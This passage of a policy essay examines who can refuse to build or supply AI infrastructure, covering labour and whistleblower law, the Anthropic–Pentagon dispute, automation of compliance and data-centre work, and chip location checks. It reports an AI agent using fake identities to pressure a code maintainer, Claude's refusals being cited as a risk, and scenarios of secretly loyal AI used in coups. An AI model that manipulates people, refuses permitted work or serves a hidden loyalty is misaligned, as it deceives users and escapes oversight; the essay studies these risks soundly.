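Acting through his union might not help. The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal labour law, bans most secondary boycotts, in which a union disrupts one company's business because of a dispute with someone else. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal secondary boycott, even though the motive was political and the union wanted nothing from the companies it harmed. Companies that lose money from such a boycott can sue the union.

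American labour law also generally does not protect partial strikes, in which workers stay on the job but refuse some of their duties, so a handler who loads every crate but one is probably unprotected. Yet refusing only particular goods allowed the Rolls-Royce workers in Scotland to keep up their boycott for four years while losing little pay.

Airline and railway staff come under a separate law, the Railway Labor Act, which requires long negotiations before most strikes. This matters for AI servers, which often travel by air.

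### A cloud engineer will not provision a cluster

Few cloud engineers belong to a union, but section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act can protect non-union employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". HR NEWS explains that this can include political advocacy, as the Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), provided that it relates to the employees' interests as employees.

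An engineer who refuses alone, for her own reasons, would normally fall outside section 7. Five engineers who refuse because a customer is building a surveillance system are acting together, but they would struggle to connect the surveillance with their own working conditions. They might have a better case if the company planned to use the cluster to automate their jobs. Even then, they would probably have to stop all work to avoid the rule on partial strikes. An employer can also permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands.

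The engineer has a different claim if her objection is religious. Employers must accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business. Federal regulators extend this rule to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones, but it does not cover political opinions. She might therefore be able to insist on working for another customer, though the company can still ask a colleague to start the cluster.

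The November 2026 rule on remote access makes some refusals easier to defend. If a customer's order would take a foreign data centre over the limit without a licence, an engineer who turns it down is refusing to help break American export law. But an engineer employed in Malaysia would probably have to rely on Malaysian law for protection.

### An electrician walks off the site

The electrician's protection depends largely on what she thinks is dangerous. In 1962 the Supreme Court protected seven machinists whose employer had fired them for leaving a bitterly cold workshop. Under another federal provision, stopping work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions is not a strike. Both cover hazards in the workplace, and a court is unlikely to apply them to harm that a model trained in the building might do to the public years later.

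Union agreements on construction projects commonly include a no-strike clause, which bars the union from stopping work while the agreement lasts. An electrician who joins a walkout over AI in breach of the clause can lose her job, and the contractor can seek damages from her union. In a second case about the Soviet boycott, the Supreme Court limited judges' power to order strikers back to work while an arbitrator decides whether a political stoppage has broken the contract. That might give the strikers some time, but it would not protect their jobs.

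The shortage of electricians may protect her better than the law does. She is free to quit for any reason, and another site would probably hire her quickly.

### Would they be safer in Britain or Sweden?

British employees can challenge an unfair dismissal once they have worked for an employer for two years, a period that falls to six months in January 2027. Refusing an illegal instruction is a good defence, but refusing a lawful and reasonable one can be a fair reason for dismissal.

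British law is also strict about what a union can strike over. The dispute must mainly concern matters such as pay, conditions or jobs, and it must be with the workers' own employer. If a union organised the boycott of Chilean jet engines today, it would probably have no protection from a lawsuit, because the dispute would be with Chile's government.

In 1977 the Court of Appeal decided that a union's threat to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind staff's request for a right to refuse projects on moral grounds looks much like that term. But later judges warned that unions can't turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by rewording their demands.

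Britain does better on reporting. Whistleblower protection starts on the first day of a job and covers agency workers and some contractors. The report can concern a breach of foreign law or a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. British law could therefore protect a data-centre technician who reported a breach of American export rules, provided he reasonably believed that the breach had happened and that reporting it was in the public interest.

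Sweden gives unions far more freedom to support each other. A union with its own collective agreement can normally take sympathy action if the original dispute is lawful, which is how dockworkers and postal staff could join the campaign against Tesla. Much of that campaign would have been an illegal secondary boycott in the United States. Swedish law limits purely political action more tightly, usually to a brief protest. Individuals have no general right to refuse work, though an employer needs objective grounds to dismiss them. Sweden's whistleblower law follows a European Union directive that extends protection to people working for contractors and suppliers.

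### Reporting a suspicious shipment

Reporting a refusal lets BIS officials warn other suppliers or detain the next shipment. Someone without the power to stop a sale can also report it.

BIS already takes tips, but the existing reward schemes are a poor fit for reporting chip smuggling. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) describes a scheme in which FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes office, pays for information about violations of sanctions laws. Prosecutors used to bring some export cases under one of those laws, but since 2018 they have had a separate statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which the scheme does not clearly cover. The article comes from a law firm that represents whistleblowers and would gain from new rewards, but the gap is real enough that the Senate has acted on it.

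The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes two other possibilities. The Justice Department has a pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers that includes export violations, and people can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. Such a lawsuit requires the government to have lost money, for example through unpaid customs duties, and a secret sale to a private Chinese company may not cause such a loss.

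The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a reward scheme at BIS. An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. On a fine of $252 million, the amount Applied Materials agreed to pay, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. But a report about a shell company might earn very little, because a company with no assets can't pay much of a fine.

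Non-US citizens would qualify, so a warehouse worker in Kuala Lumpur could claim a reward. Informants could report anonymously, although BIS might require them to identify themselves before it pays the reward. They would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, which should discourage false reports.

The bill generally bars awards to some compliance and audit staff for information they obtained through their jobs, though its wording leaves some doubt about which in-house staff this covers. They could still claim an award if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days had passed since they told a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer. The wait gives honest companies time to deal with a problem, but it is much longer than the three weeks or so in which prosecutors say $510 million of Supermicro servers were diverted.

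BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. By then most shipments would already be abroad. The bureau's enforcement staff also have more leads than they can handle, so paying for information will help much less if nobody is free to investigate it.

Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that the bill would bar employers from dismissing, harassing or discriminating against employees who lawfully report export violations. This protection would probably matter more than a reward to a compliance officer who wants to keep her career.

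The bill has not become law. The House committee sent its own version to the full House in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate passed its version unanimously in May (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the whistleblower bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

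### Reporting a danger that is not illegal

None of these schemes helps someone who worries that a lawful project is unsafe. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. He later joined 12 other current and former AI company employees in an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover their fears because the risks were not yet illegal.

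California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect them if they refuse to work.

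The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would cover more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. It offers no rewards. In late September, Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. Like the chip bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

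| Person | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Stop Stealing our Chips Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker's compliance officer | No | Probably not | Can report; award may be restricted |
| Freight worker | No | Probably not | Can report and claim an award |
| Cloud engineer | Only in a safety role at a large AI developer | Yes, if the employer counts as an AI company | Only for export violations |
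| Contractor's electrician | No | Doubtful | Only for export violations |

Congress might also weaken California's protections. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, a House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years while adding federal protection for whistleblowers. A later proposal would replace only state laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

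Even under a good law, retaliation is hard for an employee to prove. Sayidali and her co-authors describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up may assume she was dismissed for objecting.

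### Anthropic's refusal and its punishment

In 2026 the US government punished a whole company for refusing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Futurism reports that the Pentagon originally agreed not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human operator.

The Pentagon then changed its position. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

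Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that governments had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, so losing other customers was the more serious threat.

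Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had blacklisted it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also thought the Pentagon's risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of the technology.

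On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law applies only if the supplier has malicious intent, whereas the majority thought the second requires only a reasonable belief that the product is a risk. The judges pointed to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

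The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their military work, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

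On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted a rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they suggest that September's ruling may not be final.

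If that ruling stands, a cloud company that refused the Pentagon a service could face similar treatment. Judge Lin's decision offers some protection against this, but it would not protect the company's staff from their employer. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private employer can still dismiss an engineer for criticising a contract.

### Should an unelected few be able to say no?

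The Pentagon's argument against Anthropic applies to anyone with the power to block a project by refusing to take part. Voters choose a government, and the government decides how to defend the country. They did not choose Amodei, let alone a freight clerk. A person in the supply chain who blocks a lawful project makes a public decision without being accountable to the public.

A person who can refuse may also do so for poor reasons. In 2024 a supervisor at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency told relief workers in Florida to skip houses with Trump signs, and the agency dismissed her. A cloud engineer could likewise refuse customers because of their politics, and a customer who received only a vague refusal might never find out.

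Well-meaning refusals can also harm honest customers. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 chip orders are smuggling attempts, and a compliance officer holds eight of them. If she also holds 5 per cent of the honest orders, or about 50, then about 86 per cent of her holds are mistakes, even though she is good at her job. Delaying those honest orders by a few days may be justified to stop eight smuggling attempts, but permanently banning the customers would not be.

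A refusal can also send the work to someone less careful. A customer who leaves a cloud company that monitors its accounts may choose a provider that doesn't. The Pentagon has other AI suppliers, and the worker groups that backed Anthropic in February expected the Pentagon to switch quickly to models without the same limits. They asked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to refuse too, because Anthropic's refusal would achieve little if its competitors took the work.

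But many unelected people already have the power to stop things, and the public often benefits. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale automatically unless the agency objected by a deadline. Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data, despite pressure from the company, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. A BIS licensing officer who doubts an exporter's papers is in much the same position.

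Kelsey's power came from Congress, she had to give reasons, and her superiors could review her decisions. These safeguards answer much of the democratic objection to authorised refusals. A compliance officer at a private company has less formal authority, but she too applies a rule that elected politicians approved, whereas an electrician has been given no authority to decide which AI models are safe.

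### Declining to take part and blocking the project

The electrician needs much less justification if she only wants to stay out of the work. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, quit his factory job after his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits for following his religion. The factory could go on making turrets, so Thomas had not imposed his beliefs on anyone else.

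In 2015 Kim Davis, an elected county clerk in Kentucky who objected to same-sex marriage, stopped her whole office from issuing marriage licences instead of leaving the work to her deputies. A federal judge jailed her for five days, and the deputies began issuing licences. If she had asked only to be excused herself, couples could have had their licences without her acting against her conscience.

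A right not to take part needs limits. British health workers can refuse to participate in abortions, but in 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that this covers only hands-on involvement, not supervising other staff. A similar right for AI work might protect an engineer who starts a cluster but not a clerk who bills the customer.

The right to refuse is easiest to defend when somebody else can do the work, but then a refusal doesn't stop the work, so it is little use for governing AI. If the employer can't find a substitute, excusing one person gives her a veto. That is a good reason to give vetoes to officials who must explain their decisions and face appeals, and to give everyone else a right to step aside.

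Many people can also stop a project by refusing to take part, as San Francisco's dockworkers did when they all refused the same cargo. This seems easier to defend than one person's veto, because a crank or partisan can't do it alone. But a group can also be wrong or selfish, and the government may reasonably make other arrangements if the project is lawful.

Anthropic's refusal was somewhere in between. Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and by one estimate replacing it would take three months or more. For that period, Anthropic nearly had a veto over certain uses. The Pentagon could end that by changing supplier, which would have respected both Anthropic's right to decline and the government's right to carry on. The Pentagon's stronger objection was that an AI company might alter a model that soldiers already depended on. There is much less reason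 to fear this from a supplier that states its limits before signing and gives notice before withdrawing.

These distinctions are less useful when the government itself is committing the abuse, because it may also control the appeals. In March 1968 Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, saw fellow American soldiers killing Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. He landed between the two groups, helped to evacuate some survivors and reported the killings to his superiors, which helped to end the massacre. No rule gave him authority over the soldiers' operation. The army awarded him the Soldier's Medal 30 years later.

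## Could machines take over these jobs?

Software already does much of the office work at these chokepoints, while robots do little of the physical work. This is a problem for AI governance because the office jobs carry most of the authority to refuse orders. Compliance officers and cloud account managers can lawfully stop an order, but software can partly take over their work. Electricians and repair technicians are much harder to replace with machines, but they have no authority to decide who gets AI chips.

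### Export papers and cloud accounts

Exporters have long used software to compare customers' names with government blacklists. The software flags possible matches, including misspellings, and an employee decides whether each one is the blacklisted company. If it flags nothing, the order can go ahead without anyone looking at the name. The government's side is largely automatic too. When an exporter files a declaration, the Automated Export System checks the entries for errors and issues a confirmation number, normally without an official reading the declaration.

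Vendors now advertise AI that dismisses false matches, classifies products and reads end-user documents. These claims are plausible because language models are good at such tasks, but there is little independent evidence of how many smugglers the products miss. AI could be most useful for checks that busy clerks skip, such as comparing every buyer's electricity supply with its order, though it would still have trouble detecting a forged lease. As far as is publicly known, BIS officers still decide licence applications themselves.

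Cloud companies already approve small customers automatically, and the customer may now be software. In November 2024 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released AgentKit, a set of tools for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). One of the tools lets an agent check which chips are available on Hyperbolic, an online marketplace for computing power, and rent them with digital currency. A person first has to open the Hyperbolic account and give the agent an access key. Coinbase's x402 payment system, released in 2025, lets software pay for a web service one request at a time, without an account.

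AI agents can buy computing power, at least in small amounts. There is no well-documented case of an agent negotiating a contract for thousands of chips, which would normally involve the provider's sales and finance staff. An agent might avoid those staff by making many small purchases from different sellers. Agents may also pressure human reviewers. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it.

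Software also does most of the minute-to-minute work of running a cluster. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, with 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Only three required significant manual intervention, and automated systems handled the rest. In December 2025 Amazon released a preview of an AI agent that investigates faults and suggests fixes, which may leave engineers with even less to do. An engineer with the right access could still stop a training run deliberately, but a colleague could restart it.

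### Server rooms, ports and building sites

Restarting a training run does not repair a broken server. Faulty chips or their memory caused about half of Meta's interruptions, or roughly four a day. If each fault had disabled one of the cluster's 2,048 servers until a technician repaired it, a month without repairs would have left about 120 servers, or 6 per cent, out of service. The true figure would be lower, since some faults clear after a restart. Technicians would therefore have to refuse repairs for many months to seriously reduce the capacity of a cluster like this one.

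Meta is now trying to automate some of those repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers. Robots already move heavy server racks and track inventory at several sites. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots on network cables in Altoona, Iowa. It is also testing a robotic arm that turns servers off and on, and machines in Ohio that remove components and put them back.

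Cabling robots are slower than people and need supervision. Some inventory robots struggle with corners and can't tell a green light from a red one, because their cameras see only in greyscale. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. One worker thought a successful cabling robot could remove up to 80 per cent of the work in some roles. But Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

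Some of the larger claims come from suppliers. Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices, which sells parts for robots, says more and more customers want humanoid robots to run their data centres, partly because robots can work in the dark and at higher temperatures. This is evidence of demand, but little evidence that the robots can do the job.

Meta could also weaken its technicians' position without replacing them with machines. Two workers say it is developing software that would let it hire less skilled people and centralise some roles. The easier a job is to learn, the faster an employer can replace someone who refuses to do it. There are few of these workers to begin with. According to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*, Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana should create 7,500 construction jobs but only 1,000 permanent ones, and AI data centres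 typically employ between 15 and 300 people.

These numbers may understate how much automating the inventory matters for governance. A technician who finds that the servers don't match the order can tell someone outside the company. An inventory robot sends its count only to its operators, who may be the ones hiding the mismatch.

Construction is further from automation. Contractors can buy robots that mark out floors or drill holes in ceilings, and start-ups such as Bedrock Robotics are developing excavators that dig without a driver, but none of these machines can wire a building. Developers can also order power and cooling equipment in factory-built modules, which shifts some of the work from the site to factory workers. TechRepublic reports that Meta has launched programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year, which suggests that the company does not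 expect robots to replace them soon.

At some ports, including Rotterdam and Los Angeles, driverless vehicles or automatic cranes move containers around the terminal. But Rotterdam still needs lashers, the workers who fasten containers to ships, and their strike in October 2025 severely disrupted container traffic for several days. AI servers often travel by air. Airports rely heavily on manual handling, although some, such as Singapore's Changi, have tested driverless tractors.

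| Job | In routine use | On trial or newly available | Claimed but unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export screening | Blacklist matching; automatic acceptance of declarations | AI help with documents and classification | AI that reliably spots a dishonest buyer |
| Cargo handling | Driverless vehicles and cranes at some ports | Driverless tractors at airports | Cargo handling without people |
| Construction | Marking and drilling robots; factory-built modules | Self-driving excavators | Robots that can do most building trades |
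| Server repair | Moving racks; tracking inventory | Changing cables; restarting servers; reseating parts | Data centres run by humanoid robots |
| Cloud accounts | Approval of small customers | AI agents that rent chips | AI that vets large customers unaided |
| Cluster operations | Detecting faults; restarting work | AI agents that diagnose faults | Large clusters without operating staff |

### What if leaders no longer need people to cooperate?

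Powerful people have usually needed many others to carry out their plans, and those people have sometimes refused. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to win their support. The paper considers a head of state who openly deploys systems loyal to him, and a developer who builds systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person. It also warns that a few people at an AI company or in government might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

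*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the same work more cheaply, each company or government has a reason to use it, and those that hold back fall behind competitors. Strikes then lose their force, and a harmful industry that people refuse to work in can use AI instead. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

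Both arguments are mainly about whole societies, but they also apply to small decisions. If a licensing officer objects to a shipment today, her superiors may have to find another officer to approve it, and either officer could tell Congress. With an automated licensing system, the superiors would only need to change the settings. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Nobody could win over such an inspector with an evening's entertainment, as Company-1 allegedly did with Supermicro's auditor, but the inspector also would not defy its own side to protect others, as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai.

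The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar argument about the researchers who build AI in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026). He considers them irreplaceable for now, and some can get pay packages worth a billion dollars. But they are trying to automate their own work. If they succeed, he writes, they will lose their leverage before everyone else loses theirs.

This is a forecast. High pay shows that researchers have leverage now, but not that they are about to lose it. Lovely also gives an example that suggests they may not use that leverage. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders secured a promise of an independent ethics board, which met once. In 2017 they tried to break away from Google, but it raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed.

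### Why people may keep some leverage

Robots are improving more slowly than software, so electricians may still be hard to replace long after AI can do a researcher's job. That would give societies more time to respond, though nobody knows how much. It would also leave the remaining leverage with people who build and maintain the hardware. Construction workers could delay new data centres by refusing to build them, but that would have little effect on the chips already running.

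*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair criticism, because if progress depends on data centres that people have to approve and build, those people could interrupt it. American voters have already blocked some projects for other reasons.

Automation can also create new bottlenecks. If robots took over 80 per cent of the work of 100 technicians, an employer might keep 20 people for the tasks that robots can't do. A refusal by those 20 could then be as disruptive as a refusal by all 100 would have been. A group of 20 is easier to organise, but also easier to pay off. The robots also need attention. Some of Meta's have to stop to recharge, and staff have to move others between buildings by hand.

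Another reply is that developers can build AI systems to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. An export-screening system could likewise hold every order with an unresolved red flag, even if the sales director objected. It would be more reliable than many human checkers, who get tired and worry about their careers.

The weakness of AI screening is that somebody controls its settings. A company that wants 1,000 clerks to ignore red flags has to persuade or replace many of them, and one may report it, whereas one engineer can change 1,000 copies of a screening program in an afternoon. Customers may also prefer AI that refuses less. In Anthropic's case, the appeals court counted Claude's refusals as evidence that the Pentagon could reasonably treat the product as a risk.

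Automatic approval can cause trouble even when nobody means to abuse it, as it did when the Texas permit portal kept running during the governor's freeze.

### Checking where a chip is

Machines can also give human checkers better evidence. One proposal is location verification, which tests whether a chip is in the country where the exporter said it would be. In a common version, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

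If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a trusted server in Singapore can check by timing its replies. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through fibre-optic cable. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in China. A smuggler can't speed up a reply, so to make a distant chip look close, he would have to extract the secret key that proves its identity.

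A late reply is weaker evidence, since a busy network also causes delays. The method is also less useful near borders. The timing of a reply to a server in Hanoi may not show whether a chip is in northern Vietnam or just across the border in China.

Location checks would have helped in the Supermicro case, where the warehouses allegedly held replicas that did not work. An inspector who requested a cryptographic reply from each machine would have received none. But a location check does not show who is using a chip remotely, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in Malaysia.

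The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use such checks or something similar. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed from lawmakers to be included in the final package. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

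*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who says she has no legal background, quotes a definition from the committee's version of the bill that also covers "periodic on-site audits". She reads this as letting the Commerce Department choose audits instead of electronic checks. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment.

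That wording lets companies argue that location checks are not feasible yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman. But according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

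The former congressman has a better argument about substitutes. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, so buyers could avoid the rules. Customers who dislike tracked chips might similarly turn to China's Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026. It is less clear whether Huawei could also supply many foreign buyers.

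### Who can switch the check off?

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It was originally planned as an optional program that customers would install themselves, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

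The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If they were all H100s, they would fit in one data centre of about 130 megawatts. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, so it does not expect the software to replace these inspections.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool uses a program on the customer's servers to collect data about the chips and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool can only read information, so it can't switch the chips off remotely. It provides cryptographic proof of identity only for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, which leaves out the H100s and H200s in several of the smuggling cases. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the technique on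 H100s, so Nvidia could perhaps extend it.

The customer can presumably stop the reports by removing the program or cutting its connection. Nvidia would see that the chips had stopped reporting, but somebody would have to decide what that meant. At the fault rate in Meta's training run, roughly 24 of 100,000 chips would fail on an average day, probably too many to investigate individually. A thousand servers that stopped reporting in the same week would be much easier to notice.

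Nvidia can also weaken the check, since it receives the data and decides how to respond. It has not announced a timetable or any penalties for customers who don't comply. Cutting off a large customer would cost it sales, so it has the same conflict of interest as a compliance officer who holds up a big order. BIS could use the tool during inspections, but an official who saw only what Nvidia and the customer chose to show her would still depend on both.

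Others worry that built-in location checks will give outsiders too much power over the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks could make the systems less secure. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States hidden access to its chips, which Nvidia denies. Security specialists cited by TRT World think location checks can work without exposing customers' data. A program that only reads data should be less risky than one that can disable a chip, though attackers might still exploit a flaw in it.

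### Contracts and laws that require a person

Some unions have negotiated limits on automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Its new contract, which members ratified in February 2025 with almost 99 per cent in favour, runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which work without any human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment, but they must agree on staffing and job protections with the union. Press reports at the time said employers would also have to add workers when they added semi-automated cranes.

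The contract preserves the dockworkers' ability to stop cargo by striking, because the port can't run without them. But it gives a crane operator no authority to decide whether a container should leave, and doesn't cover airports. The west-coast dockworkers' union, whose San Francisco members boycotted South African cargo in 1984, instead accepted the employers' right to automate in 2008 in return for other protections.

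The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, want the law to keep a person in self-driving vehicles. Bomey reports that their president, Sean O'Brien, is campaigning to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the streets unless they carry a "safety operator". Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, says the effort is misguided because trucking is dangerous and bad for drivers' health. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

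The campaign is about jobs and road safety, but a driver could also be a useful witness if he were told to deliver AI servers to a warehouse with no power supply.

### Deciding and signing

A rule can keep a person in a job without giving her anything to decide. In May 2025 Aurora put a human observer back in the driver's seat of its trucks at the request of the manufacturer, Paccar. Aurora said the observer was not necessary and its software would keep driving the trucks.

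In an office, the difference between deciding and signing is harder to see. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals to pay for treatment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each with the help of a computer system. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. Bomey notes that the AFL-CIO is now pushing states to bar AI from making health-care decisions without human oversight, but a 1.2-second review by a doctor might satisfy a badly written law.

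European data-protection law deals with this problem more directly by giving people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. Regulators have said that a human reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even when an employee formally approves or rejects the loan. These rules protect individuals, so they would not apply to a company's order for chips, but an export law could include a similar rule.

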